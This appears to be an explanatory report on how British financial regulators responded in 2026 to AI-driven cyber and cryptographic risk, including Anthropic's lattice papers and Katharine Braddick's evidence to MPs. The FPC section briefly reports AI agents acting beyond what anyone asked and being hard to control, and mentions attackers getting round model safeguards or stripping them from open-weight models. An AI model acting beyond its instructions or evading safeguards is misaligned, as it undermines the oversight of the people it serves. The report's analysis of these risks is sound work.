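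Bailey's letter gave only a general assessment, so it doesn't show how well prepared British banks were. He explained that the information the Bank had gathered from individual firms was confidential. The July report suggests that the weak points were likely to be at smaller firms, which often have simpler systems but also have fewer specialists and less money to install fixes quickly.

The industry was already worried about cyber attacks before Mythos. The Bank ran a survey in the first half of 2026, before developers announced the latest models. In it, 82% of respondents named cyber attack among the five biggest risks to the British financial system, and 26% called it the biggest.

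### The limits on attackers, and how long they lasted

Bailey said that success in a simulation did not show that a model could reliably attack a well-defended company, and that AISI's tests had no defenders trying to stop the attack. He said the most advanced models still struggled to work reliably and undetected over long periods, and were expensive to run at scale. He added that developers restricted access to the most powerful ones, and that so far people seemed to have used them mainly for defence.

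The FPC did not expect these barriers to hold for long. In its July report, it argued that attackers might steal a model, take over a trusted user's account or get round the safeguards. The price of running a model of a given ability had been falling. The FPC was also concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI's evidence suggested that these might be only four to eight months behind the best restricted models, and that users could often remove their safeguards easily. On that estimate, open-weight models would match the Mythos of April 2026 between August and December that year.

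By late November there was evidence that at least two of the limits had weakened. In the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the FPC identified open-weight models as an area of notable progress since July, which makes restricted access a less useful barrier. It also reported that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had become more sophisticated, which weakened the argument that models could not sustain a long operation. The FPC added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control such agents, alone or in groups. It now had to consider agents that did things nobody had asked them to do, as well as criminals' use of AI, which had been the main danger in July.

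### Three scenarios, all about software

The FPC used three scenarios in its July report because it could not tell how quickly attackers and defenders would adapt. The scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Scenario | What would have to happen | Effect on finance |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders stay ahead | AI gains few new attacking abilities, these spread slowly to criminals, and firms adapt quickly | The backlog of unrepaired flaws stays roughly stable, but constant patching causes strain and some outages |
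| Shared suppliers become the weak point | AI improves but still cannot reliably attack well-defended targets by itself. Large firms adapt while some smaller firms and suppliers lag | Trouble at one supplier, or in energy or telecoms, disrupts several firms at once |
| Attackers pull ahead | AI improves rapidly, attackers soon obtain it, and firms adapt too slowly | The backlog rises sharply, and disruption may spread through payments, trading and settlement |

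Even in the most favourable scenario, banks would divert money and staff to defence for years, and might come to depend on a handful of AI companies to find and repair their flaws. In the least favourable scenario, many firms might have to install emergency repairs before anyone had tested them properly, while suppliers struggled to help all their customers at once.

The FPC measured danger by the number of known flaws that firms had not yet repaired. That measure works poorly for cryptography, because breaking a widely used public-key method might add only one entry to the backlog but would expose every firm that used it. The scenario about shared suppliers is the closest match, since a cryptographic method is a component that almost everyone shares.

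Bailey's letter discussed individual banks first and then the financial system as a whole. The Bank intended to focus its cyber stress tests more on disruption at many firms at once and on failures that spread through technology suppliers. It was considering whether critical services needed stronger ways to recover, and whether firms should share more information and coordinate their responses. Bailey also expected the Treasury to name the first critical third parties within days. These ideas would also be useful in a cryptographic emergency, although Bailey did not mention cryptography in the letter.

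### Where encryption enters

The July report discusses encryption only at the end of its chapter on frontier AI, in a passage on quantum computers. The FPC argued that AI's surprisingly fast progress showed that other technologies, including quantum computing, might also advance faster than expected. It advised firms to start planning their migration to post-quantum cryptography immediately, because the work was large and banks plan their technology spending years ahead.

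The advice was that firms should map where they use cryptography, as part of a wider record of their systems, software and data. They should also ask their important suppliers how they were preparing, since weaknesses at the companies that run a bank's services can put the bank at risk. Their plans should be flexible enough to speed up if quantum computers, technical standards, suppliers' products or "the threat environment" changed.

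The Bank had already begun to build scenarios in which attackers collect encrypted data to read later, according to *Regulating for innovation*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields. It was also trying out briefings for its supervisors on quantum risks.

In July, AI was relevant to encryption because it gave banks another reason to find out what their systems contained, and because it was an example of a technology that had advanced faster than forecast. The FPC did not warn that an AI system might find a new mathematical attack that works on ordinary computers. The report's reference to the threat environment is broad enough to cover such an attack, but a bank reading it in July would probably have taken it to mean quantum computers and criminals. Mapping cryptography and questioning suppliers would help in either case.

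### August to November

Bailey raised the concern again at the end of August, this time as head of the Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates financial regulators. Roland (2026), in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*, reports that Bailey sent a two-page letter to the G20 group of large economies, warning that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders". The letter, too, was about cyber security in general.

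On 19 November the Bank, the PRA and the FCA published practices for preparing for and recovering from cyber attacks. News reports differed over how firm the authorities were being. The headline of Investment Week's *UK regulators set cyberattack expectations as incidents rise* (2026) refers to "expectations", but the article describes proposed guidance. Shepherd (2026), in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*, calls the practices advice and highlights the idea that boards should take responsibility for cyber security. Under either description the practices were not binding, but the operational resilience rules behind them are, so a bank that did not follow the practices would still have to show that it could keep its important services running.

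The practices show most clearly how the regulators' focus had changed since January. The Treasury Committee had first asked whether senior managers understood the AI their own firms used. Ten months later, the authorities were asking boards to take charge of defending their firms against outsiders, some of whom would be using AI.

A week later, on 26 November, the FPC reported that cyber and operational risks had risen significantly. It now saw them as a more prominent threat to financial stability, partly because firms relied on the same technologies and providers. Business Quarter reports that the Bank also identified cryptographic migration as a priority in this review.

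In July the FPC had told firms in general to start planning and be ready to accelerate. By the beginning of December it was calling on systemically important firms, those whose failure could damage the wider financial system, to move faster than the NCSC's roadmap. It makes sense to start with large banks, even though they have more systems to change. They can persuade suppliers to develop new products and push payment systems to support new methods, and smaller banks can then use the results.

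In the same weeks, the Bank created a Systemic Resilience Council to bring regulators together with senior figures from financial firms and from the companies that run the sector's infrastructure. According to Business Quarter, its members would help set shared priorities for resilience, and its first meeting was due on 2 December. Bailey had raised the question of closer cooperation in July because of software flaws and shared suppliers. Cryptographic migration is at least as strong a reason for cooperation, because no bank can finish it alone.

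The most direct warning about encryption before the hearing came at an industry roundtable. *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security* (Clancy, 2026) reports that the Bank stressed the need to deal quickly with vulnerable cryptography. Risk.net published the article at 4.30 a.m. on 30 November, the day Anthropic released its four lattice papers. The roundtable had already taken place, so the papers did not prompt the Bank's call for speed, whose stated subject was still the quantum threat.

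Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption first appeared in the year's warnings in July, as a problem that quantum computers would one day expose. Braddick's warning to MPs on 1 December appears to be the first clear public warning from a British financial regulator that AI itself might speed up the mathematics of an attack.

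## The lattice papers of 30 November 2026

Anthropic published its four papers hours before Braddick's hearing. They appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub at about 11 a.m. on 1 December in New Zealand, which was 10 p.m. on 30 November in London. The time comes from comments by Steven Galbraith, a mathematician at the University of Auckland, in Ilanko's *AI company finds weakness in future cybersecurity* (2026). The papers bear on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the lattice methods that banks are moving to, not on the RSA and elliptic-curve methods that most of their systems still use.

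Anthropic credits the results to "an internal research Claude model", according to News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). People outside the company cannot use that model. AI models also wrote the papers' accompanying formal proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that AI models also compared the theorem statements in Lean with those in the papers.

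Checks like these are valuable because attacks on lattices involve long arguments that are easy to get wrong. In April 2024 the computer scientist Yilei Chen published a quantum attack on lattice problems that worried cryptographers for about a week, until other researchers found an error in one step that Chen did not know how to repair.

Anthropic shared drafts of the papers with outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). Several of those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 specialists from universities and industry, which published its assessment on the same day as the papers. Giving experts time to examine a weakness before it becomes public is normal in computer security, and the group welcomed it.

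### What the main paper proves

The main paper, *Galactic quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for integral and module lattices*, is 283 pages long. Module lattices are the structured lattices that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. Each has k components, and each component is a list of n numbers that a fixed algebraic rule links. Mathematicians call n the degree and k the rank.

ML-KEM's security depends on the difficulty of a problem called Module-LWE, where LWE stands for "learning with errors". The attacker sees many equations that contain secret numbers, and each equation is off by a small random amount. School algebra would solve the equations if they were exact, but with the errors and enough unknowns, nobody has a practical way to find the secret numbers.

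Anthropic's model found a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of this problem, and some related ones, faster than any earlier method once n is large enough. The Cryptography Incident Review Group gives its running time, for a fixed number of components, as

n^(c log n),

leaving out less important factors. Here c is a constant that depends on k. Mathematicians call this growth quasi-polynomial, and it lies between two more familiar kinds. If an attack takes n³ steps, which is polynomial growth, doubling n multiplies the work by eight. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, which is exponential growth, doubling n squares the work. Under quasi-polynomial growth, each doubling of n multiplies the work by more than the last one did, but for large n the increase is far smaller than under exponential growth.

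Designers want the attacker's work to grow exponentially, because a modest increase in key size then makes a system much more secure. According to the review group, the standards' security against quantum computers would rise much more slowly with increasing n than cryptographers had believed.

The speed-up comes from the extra algebraic pattern in structured lattices. Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the most practical earlier attacks ignore that pattern and treat a structured lattice like any other. One of three independent researchers who confirmed the attack to NPR, the American public radio network, said that "as a theoretical matter this does come as a surprise", according to KQED's *Anthropic Has Found a Theoretical Way to Crack Advanced Encryption*.

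The algorithm needs a large quantum computer. Anthropic told the reviewers that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. The review group does mention other recent attacks on structured lattices that work on ordinary computers. Their running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. They use a separate AI result, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems always take exponential time.

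### Why a better growth rate may be no use to an attacker

A growth rate describes how quickly the computation needed for an attack rises as a system gets bigger, not how much is needed at any particular size. The two formulas below illustrate this. They are invented and do not describe Anthropic's algorithm or the computation needed to break any real system.

Suppose a system has size s. Method A breaks it in 2^(s/4) steps, and Method B breaks it in 2^(8L²) steps, where L is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to s. For example, if s is 1,024, L is 10.

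| Size s | L | Steps for method A | Steps for method B | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | 2¹⁶ | 2²⁸⁸ | A |
| 1,024 | 10 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁸⁰⁰ | A |
| 4,096 | 12 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹¹⁵² | A |
| 8,192 | 13 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2¹³⁵² | B |
| 65,536 | 16 | 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | B |

Method B's exponent grows more slowly than method A's. When s doubles from 4,096 to 8,192, A's exponent also doubles, while B's rises by only 200. From then on, B needs less computation, and its advantage keeps growing. Specialists call this kind of result "asymptotic" because it describes what happens as the size increases without limit.

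If everyone uses the system at size 1,024, an attacker would need 2²⁵⁶ steps with A, which is already infeasible, and 2⁸⁰⁰ with B. However impressive B is as mathematics, its discovery does not affect the users' security.

But a later researcher might improve B. If the 8 in its formula fell to 2, B would take 2²⁰⁰ steps at size 1,024 and become the faster method at that size, although its step count would still grow in the same kind of way. Nobody could carry out an attack of 2²⁰⁰ steps, but cryptographers study such attacks because improvements to them reduce a system's safety margin.

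### The cost of attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA

Both standards keep n at 256 in every version. ML-KEM-512 has two components of 256 numbers each, ML-KEM-768 has three and ML-KEM-1024 has four. The designers added security by raising k, the number of components, whereas the new algorithm gains its advantage as n grows. In the review group's formula, a larger k also raises the exponent, so each extra component sharply increases the estimated computation needed for the attack.

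Ryan adds that an attack's success depends heavily on details such as the size of the random errors. FN-DSA, another lattice-based signature scheme that NIST has selected, uses values of n up to 1,024, which Ryan also considers much smaller than the attack requires.

To estimate how many operations the attack would need, the review group used AI models to help optimise it. The group found that, even under assumptions that favoured the attacker, breaking the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, or about 10³⁰¹. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had carried out a billion billion operations a second since the Big Bang, the total would be about 10¹¹⁶.

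Computer scientists call such algorithms "galactic", and Anthropic used the word in its own title. Galbraith compares one such algorithm to a recipe that needs "more eggs than can be produced by all the chickens in the world".

The existing attacks need far less computation, though they are also out of reach. NIST intended ML-KEM-512 to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which has 2¹²⁸ possible keys. The computation needed for the new attack would therefore have to fall by a factor of more than 2⁸⁰⁰ before it could compete with the existing ones. Such a large reduction may be possible, because researchers who improve such an algorithm often reduce the exponent itself. A single improvement that halved an exponent of 1,000 would cut the computation by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰.

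The review group thinks it "reasonable to expect that the attack will be improved in the near future". It leaves open whether any improvement will reduce the computation needed to break the standards at the sizes people use. Researchers might make the attack far faster and still leave it slower than the old ones. They might also find that the algebraic pattern helps at small sizes in a way nobody has yet noticed. Anthropic reported that it had tried and failed to extend the method into a practical threat to widely used systems.

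Martin reports that ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a company that handles connections for many websites. Most of those connections use a hybrid, such as Google Chrome's pairing of ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method. That pairing would help if someone broke ML-KEM with an ordinary computer. It would not stop a much improved version of Anthropic's attack, because a quantum computer large enough to run the attack could almost certainly break the elliptic-curve half with Shor's algorithm. Protecting against that attack requires two post-quantum methods based on different mathematics.

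### Three papers that support unstructured lattices

The other three papers strengthen the theoretical case for cryptography based on unstructured lattices. The model also found no better quantum attack on the mainstream systems of this kind. The review group regards the two findings together as "meaningful evidence" that these systems can resist quantum computers.

The second finding is harder to weigh than the first, because a failed search for an attack is only as informative as the search was thorough, while a proof has the same value however long it took to find. Galbraith points out that Anthropic had not reported how long the project lasted or what the computing cost. The review group asked AI companies to publish in future what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

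Schemes based on unstructured lattices need larger keys. FrodoKEM, a well-known example, has a public key of 9,616 bytes in its smallest standard version, compared with 800 bytes for ML-KEM-512. A bank's web server could probably handle the larger key, but a payment card or an old hardware security module might not.

There are also alternatives that use no lattices. Otto notes that NIST has chosen HQC, which relies on different mathematics, as a backup. HQC is for agreeing keys, and SLH-DSA already offers a lattice-free method for signatures. If structured lattices did fail, systems could switch to these methods, although few products support them yet.

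### What the reviewers and the NCSC advised

The review group advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. Even with the newly discovered attack on the post-quantum methods, the old ones are much weaker against a quantum computer. Breaking an RSA-2048 key would take billions of quantum operations (roughly 2³²), while the new attack on the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A bank that delayed its migration because of the papers would rely on the weaker methods for longer.

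The group also recommended the highest security level that each application can support. For key agreement, that means ML-KEM-1024 where possible. Its public key is 1,568 bytes, about twice the size of the smallest version's. The group encouraged hybrids and agile designs, and urged NIST and other standards bodies to give priority to additional methods based on diverse designs, "even at some cost in efficiency". The last recommendation goes furthest because it implies that the current standards rely too much on one family of mathematics.

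A spokesperson for Britain's NCSC told Martin on 1 December that the main goal should still be to plan and carry out a migration to post-quantum cryptography. The agency judged that the papers posed no real threat to ML-KEM or ML-DSA, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026). The NCSC said a practical attack would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer".

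Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to keep to the existing timetable, including the 2031 date for high-priority systems. He also said their business plans should "reflect the investment needed for this transition". He wanted them to spend some of that money on getting a clear view of their data, assets and suppliers, which would bring other security benefits.

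The NCSC's judgement is firmer than the review group's, but the two are compatible because the agency assessed the attack as Anthropic published it, while the group also considered what researchers might do with it next. Neither assessment covers the withheld findings about cryptography now in use. Martin reported Whitehouse as saying on 3 December that those findings were "not in the same ballpark".

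Ryan advised organisations that already use the new standards to do nothing for now. Ryan thought that changing keys or methods in a hurry carried a greater risk of exposing data than the papers did, because people make mistakes when they rush. As of 1 December, NIST had not commented. Ryan expected experts to need weeks or months to work out what the result means for the standards, but thought they should reassess the strength of the keys.

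### Was the episode hype?

Rumours had circulated for about two weeks before publication, about as long as outsiders had had the drafts. Some people on social media claimed that an AI company had broken RSA. Martin reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted about a "very significant" result but said that it did not concern RSA. On Saturday 28 November, *The Guardian* reported that leading AI companies were holding back important findings about cryptography. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 15% on Monday 30 November, when it had been a public company for eleven days, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*.

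After such a build-up, the papers disappointed many people. Tangermann called the revelation a "nothing burger". Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, accused Anthropic of deliberate scaremongering and complained that security staff had lost time answering questions about it. Some specialists were critical too. Galbraith said the result "was over-hyped" and headlines about cracked encryption were unjustified. According to News Wire, Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne objected to how long the speculation had lasted before anyone could read the papers.

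The critics are right about the rumours and the headlines. Nobody had broken RSA, and no bank needed to change anything on 1 December. Two weeks of private review also gave the speculation time to grow. Walsh's point about wasted work is plausible, though Walsh gives no figures.

The charge of a stunt has much less support. A rise in the share price reflects what investors believed, but it doesn't show who started the rumours. Anthropic called its algorithm "galactic" in the title and wrote on the page hosting the papers that the algorithm was not practical against ML-KEM or ML-DSA. A company that wanted to frighten people would have had little reason to do either.

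According to Tangermann, Ryan raised a different objection in *The Wall Street Journal*, that nobody can test the weakness because no quantum computer is large enough. That is true of the attack, but the result is a theorem about how many steps the attack takes, and a computer can check the proof without carrying out the attack.

Anthropic said the findings had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and called the findings a limited signal that researchers might find further weaknesses. It still described ML-KEM and ML-DSA as two of "the strongest public key algorithms available", Otto reports. So Anthropic and its critics agreed that the papers had no immediate consequences for security, but differed over whether the result deserved so much attention.

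The evidence supports a modest loss of confidence in structured lattices. Before November, cryptographers could reasonably hope that the algebraic pattern in these lattices gave an attacker no important advantage. The new theorem shows that it does give an important advantage to an attacker with a quantum computer when n is large enough. Nobody has shown that this is also true when n is 256, and the reviewers' estimates suggest that the present algorithm gives no important advantage at that size.

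How surprising the theorem is depends on how hard researchers had looked for one. The essay *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024), on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's website, discusses Chen's failed attack and notes that researchers had spent decades trying to break lattice systems with ordinary computers but had done much less work on quantum attacks. It predicts that there were "certainly more results to be discovered". The new algorithm is a quantum attack, so it provides little evidence about how well the standards resist ordinary computers.

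The November result was also the second time in 2026 that one of Anthropic's models had found a weakness in a lattice scheme. In July, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. The attack affected no live system, and it is not direct evidence against the standards because HAWK depends on a different lattice problem from ML-KEM. The two results, about four months apart, show that AI models can make original advances against this type of cryptography.

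For a bank, the speed of such discoveries matters more than this theorem. The migration timetable assumes that the new methods will last for decades and that banks will have years of warning before any trouble. Outside experts had two weeks with this result before everyone else saw it, which was enough only because the attack was impractical. Anthropic has not said how much time and money it spent, so it is hard to judge how soon another model might find something worse.

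## What the Prudential Regulation Authority told MPs on 1 December 2026

Katharine Braddick gave evidence to the Treasury Committee on Tuesday 1 December, the day after Anthropic published the lattice papers. She told MPs that regulators were concerned about recent cryptographic research and its possible effects on financial institutions. She urged banks and insurers to prepare contingency plans for possible weaknesses in their cryptography. The fullest press account, by Business Quarter, paraphrases her throughout. It does not report what question she was answering, which MP asked it or whether other witnesses spoke.

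Parliament does not appear to have published a transcript by 5 December. A delay of a few days is normal. UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2026) shows that the transcript of the PRA's 21 January hearing came out on 26 January. Until the December transcript appears, readers who rely on press reports cannot be sure of Braddick's exact words.

A second account comes closer to describing her reasoning but is less reliable. CFi.CN's *英国监管紧急警告前沿AI或破解银行加密系统* (2026), roughly "British regulator urgently warns frontier AI may break bank encryption", is a short item on a Chinese financial news site. It reports the head of the PRA as saying that people had expected the threat to encryption to come mainly from quantum computers, that frontier AI now seemed to be a new threat, and that she was very worried about the cryptography that protects the global financial system. The item cites no source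 and paraphrases her English remarks in Chinese, so it is only a guide to their general sense.

### Whose warning it was

Both accounts attribute the advice to the PRA, not the FCA. The two are easy to confuse because headline writers call both "watchdogs". Some coverage of the joint practices of 19 November called the authorities "financial watchdogs". Business Quarter's headline uses the plural "regulators", although the article reports advice from Braddick alone.

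Braddick is also the Bank of England's deputy governor for prudential regulation, according to the transcript of her April hearing, the Treasury Committee's *Appointment of Katharine Braddick as Deputy Governor for Prudential Regulation* (2026). In that post she sits on the FPC, which had been pressing large firms to replace their cryptography faster. So she already knew the Bank's position on migration well when she told MPs about contingency plans.

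She may not have been the only witness, because the head of the PRA usually brings colleagues to these sessions. The Treasury Committee lists four witnesses for January 2026: Sam Woods, then chief executive; a Bank official responsible for prudential policy; and two outside members of the Prudential Regulation Committee, which takes the PRA's most important decisions. Three attended in April 2025.

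The advice covered insurers as well as banks. Insurers process fewer urgent payments, but a life insurer may hold a customer's medical history for decades, which makes its records a good target for anyone who collects encrypted data to decrypt later. An insurer also has to prove years afterwards what a policyholder agreed to, and may rely on digital signatures to do so.

Banks also depend on the cryptography of organisations that Braddick's advice did not reach. The FCA supervises many payment firms that the PRA does not, the Bank oversees the main payment systems separately, and most software suppliers have no financial regulator. Braddick also told MPs that the new Systemic Resilience Council, which includes the companies that run the sector's infrastructure, would hold its first meeting the next day.

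### Three things she could have meant

"Prepare for weaknesses in your encryption" could refer to three different tasks. Suppose a bank protects its link to a payment system with an elliptic-curve method and plans to replace that method with ML-KEM in 2031.

- It could finish the migration sooner, for example by moving the replacement forward to 2029.
- It could prepare for the old method to fail first, by deciding how it would keep payments going if someone broke the elliptic-curve method in 2028.
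- It could prepare for the new standard to fail, by building the 2031 link so that engineers can later swap ML-KEM for something else.

Braddick's reported words best support the reading that banks should prepare for a cryptographic method to fail before they finish migrating. A contingency plan covers something that may never happen, and every bank already expects to migrate. According to CFi.CN, she was concerned about the cryptography that protects the financial system, which in December 2026 was still mainly RSA and elliptic-curve methods.

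Her words could also cover a failure of the new standards. Business Quarter reports that she referred to weaknesses in "cryptographic systems" in general, and the four papers that came out just before she spoke concern ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The article then discusses cryptographic agility, which would help a bank replace a new standard that failed, but it attributes that advice to the NCSC.

Neither account reports that she asked for the migration to be finished sooner, so there is little support for reading her evidence that way. The Bank did stress speed elsewhere, at the industry roundtable that Clancy reported on 30 November. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026) reports that on 2 December it also told lenders to move to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible. Readers who saw all these reports in the same week could easily have taken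 them for a single message.

The difference matters because the three jobs can compete. A bank that rushes to install ML-KEM everywhere shortens the time it relies on RSA and elliptic curves. But if its engineers save time by hard-coding ML-KEM into each system, the bank will find it harder to cope with a weakness in structured lattices. And a bank that spends its whole budget on the migration may be unable to respond if the old method fails halfway through.

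### How well the public evidence supported her

The research published by the day Braddick spoke did not show that AI had replaced quantum computers as the main danger. The new algorithm in the lattice papers itself needs a large quantum computer, and far more steps than any real machine could carry out. If she did contrast quantum computers with frontier AI, as CFi.CN reports, she claimed more than the papers show.

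The papers do support the more modest claim that AI can find results specialists have missed, so it is harder to assume that today's cryptographic methods will last until banks have replaced them.

A calculation shows why that is enough to justify a contingency plan. The percentages are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone finds a practical way to break a particular method with an ordinary computer. Over the nine years to the end of 2035, when the NCSC wants the migration finished, the total chance is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9%. If AI raises the yearly chance to 3%, that becomes about 24%. At the 3% rate, a bank that replaces the method by the end of 2031 is exposed for five years instead of nine, and the chance of a break in that time is about 14%.

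With these numbers, migrating earlier removes a good part of the risk. But if each bank depended on a different method with the same odds, about one in seven would still need its contingency plan. In practice, banks share the same few methods, so they would all need their plans at once or not at all. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the replacement method also fails.

Some press coverage mixed this risk with others. CFi.CN states that Anthropic's algorithm can break some post-quantum standards, without explaining that the attack is far from practical. It also cites unnamed experts who say AI can help attackers find outdated code libraries and badly managed keys. That danger is real, but a bank can fix those faults itself, which it could not do if the mathematics failed.

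### What force the statement has

Braddick was giving evidence to a committee, which does not create a new rule or set a deadline. When the PRA wants a new rule, it normally publishes a draft, invites comments and then adds the final text to its rulebook. It also publishes supervisory statements, which explain how it expects firms to meet the rules, but Braddick's evidence was not one of these.

The PRA's statements to MPs were less formal than the non-binding practices of 19 November, which Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have* (2026) describes as separate from the authorities' consultation on cyber security. A bank with no plan for a cryptographic failure was therefore subject to the same rules on 2 December as on 30 November.

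Even so, a bank would be unwise to ignore her. The PRA's supervisors meet large firms regularly and decide what to ask them. In spring 2027, for example, a supervisor could ask a bank what it would do if the signature method on its payment messages became unsafe. The operational resilience rules that the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury cited in May would apply, even though no rule requires a document called a "cryptographic contingency plan". If the bank cannot explain how it would cope, the supervisor can treat that as a weakness and use the PRA's powers to make the bank fix it.

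Braddick, the head of the PRA, has said in public that cryptography might fail and that firms should plan for it, so a board would struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the risk. The PRA would struggle to argue this too, and MPs can call Braddick back to ask how many firms have a plan and how many have tested one. Neither press account mentions a deadline for the plans or a survey to find out which firms have them. Without one or the other, a busy bank may well put the work off.

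Neither account reports that Braddick said anyone had broken a bank's encryption, and Business Quarter states that the new research did not show this. Neither reports that she named an algorithm banks should stop using. The dates in the NCSC's timetable did not change.

### The timing

Other events took place before and after the hearing that week, and some accounts confuse the dates. CFi.CN, for example, places a joint statement by US agencies on the same day as Braddick's evidence, when it came a day later. The events happened in the following order.

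- **Monday 30 November:** Anthropic published the lattice papers at about 10 p.m. London time.
- **Tuesday 1 December:** Braddick gave her evidence. On the same day the NCSC said the papers posed no practical threat to the new standards.
- **Wednesday 2 December:** the US National Security Agency and two other agencies warned of discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The Systemic Resilience Council met for the first time.
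- **Thursday 3 December:** the NCSC confirmed that those discoveries were separate from the lattice papers.

The public record does not show whether Braddick knew on 1 December about the discovery that the Americans announced the next day. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC told journalists on 3 December that the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, as Martin reported. He referred questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, to the National Security Agency. His account establishes that the NCSC knew by 3 December, but not what the PRA knew two days earlier. The lattice papers alone were reason enough for a regulator to raise the subject with MPs.

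MPs had heard about a different AI danger the day before. In the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), Andy Burnham told Commons select committee chairs that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions on Friday 27 November. Meg Hillier, who chairs both the Liaison Committee and the Treasury Committee, opened the session by asking about the attack. Burnham said the department had followed a well-rehearsed plan, taking services offline as a precaution while regular payments continued, and that there was no evidence at that point that the attackers had taken personal data.

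Although an attack on a department's computers is a different problem from a weakness in the mathematics of cryptography, the department's response shows what a contingency plan is for. Staff had already decided which services they could switch off and which payments had to continue, so they did not have to work that out during the attack.

### Reactions

The hearing drew little public reaction, and no bank, insurer or trade body appears to have responded to Braddick's evidence by 5 December. That may be because the advice was general and imposed no immediate cost, or because the American announcement drew attention away from it within a day. The Science Media Centre collected comments from specialists, but they were responding to technology companies that had urged organisations to upgrade their encryption faster. Their comments are relevant to the migration but were not a response to Braddick's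 evidence.

The clearest response from an MP came from outside the Treasury Committee. On 4 December the chair of the Commons technology committee called for urgent regulation in response to warnings that AI could threaten internet encryption, according to Politics Home's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026). The call was not necessarily a reply to Braddick, because the US agencies and the NCSC had also issued warnings by then.

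The Prime Minister's office took a calmer tone. It agreed with the US assessment that recent AI breakthroughs might pose a serious risk to encryption but that the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). Braddick's advice fits that assessment, because firms can best write and test a contingency plan before the danger is close.

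New legislation is also less urgent for banks and insurers than the technology committee chair's call for it might suggest, because the PRA's powers already cover their cryptography. The case for new law is stronger for their suppliers. The Treasury's power to designate critical third parties suits a small number of very important companies, but a bank's cryptography may come from dozens of smaller ones.

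## The second set of findings and the response in Britain, 2 to 5 December 2026

On Wednesday 2 December, the day after Braddick's hearing, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography already in use. Neither the agencies nor the companies had named the affected algorithms by 5 December, so British banks had to respond to the warning without published technical details.

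### The American warnings of 2 December

The US National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence and protects the American government's most sensitive networks. It addressed its advisory to the owners, operators and vendors of "national security systems", the networks that carry classified and military information. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency urged them to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography.

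Besides the new discoveries, the NSA was worried about adversaries already collecting encrypted data to read later. It also warned that equipment bought without quantum-resistant protection could stay vulnerable for years and be expensive to replace. This warning was pressing because new purchases for these networks must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

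Much of the accompanying guidance would be familiar to a bank that had started its migration. Operators should list the public-key algorithms they use, modernise their certificate systems and decide what to do about equipment that cannot take updates. They should also move to TLS 1.3, the latest version, and find and remove several methods the government has not approved. Where a system cannot be upgraded yet, the NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

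The NSA did not say that anyone had broken or weakened the methods on the removal list, and none of them is approved for these networks. Even so, some readers took the list as a clue to the secret findings.

The other document was for technology companies and the firms that run critical services, including financial services. The NSA issued it jointly with the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. In the text on the NSA's website, the agencies call advanced AI "super intelligence", or SI, and say recent models can solve some of the hardest open problems in mathematics.

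The agencies wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, they judged that the recent advances did not "present an immediate and widespread threat" to it. Strictly, that wording rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. According to The News International's paraphrase, the British Prime Minister's office went further and ruled out any threat that was either immediate or widespread.

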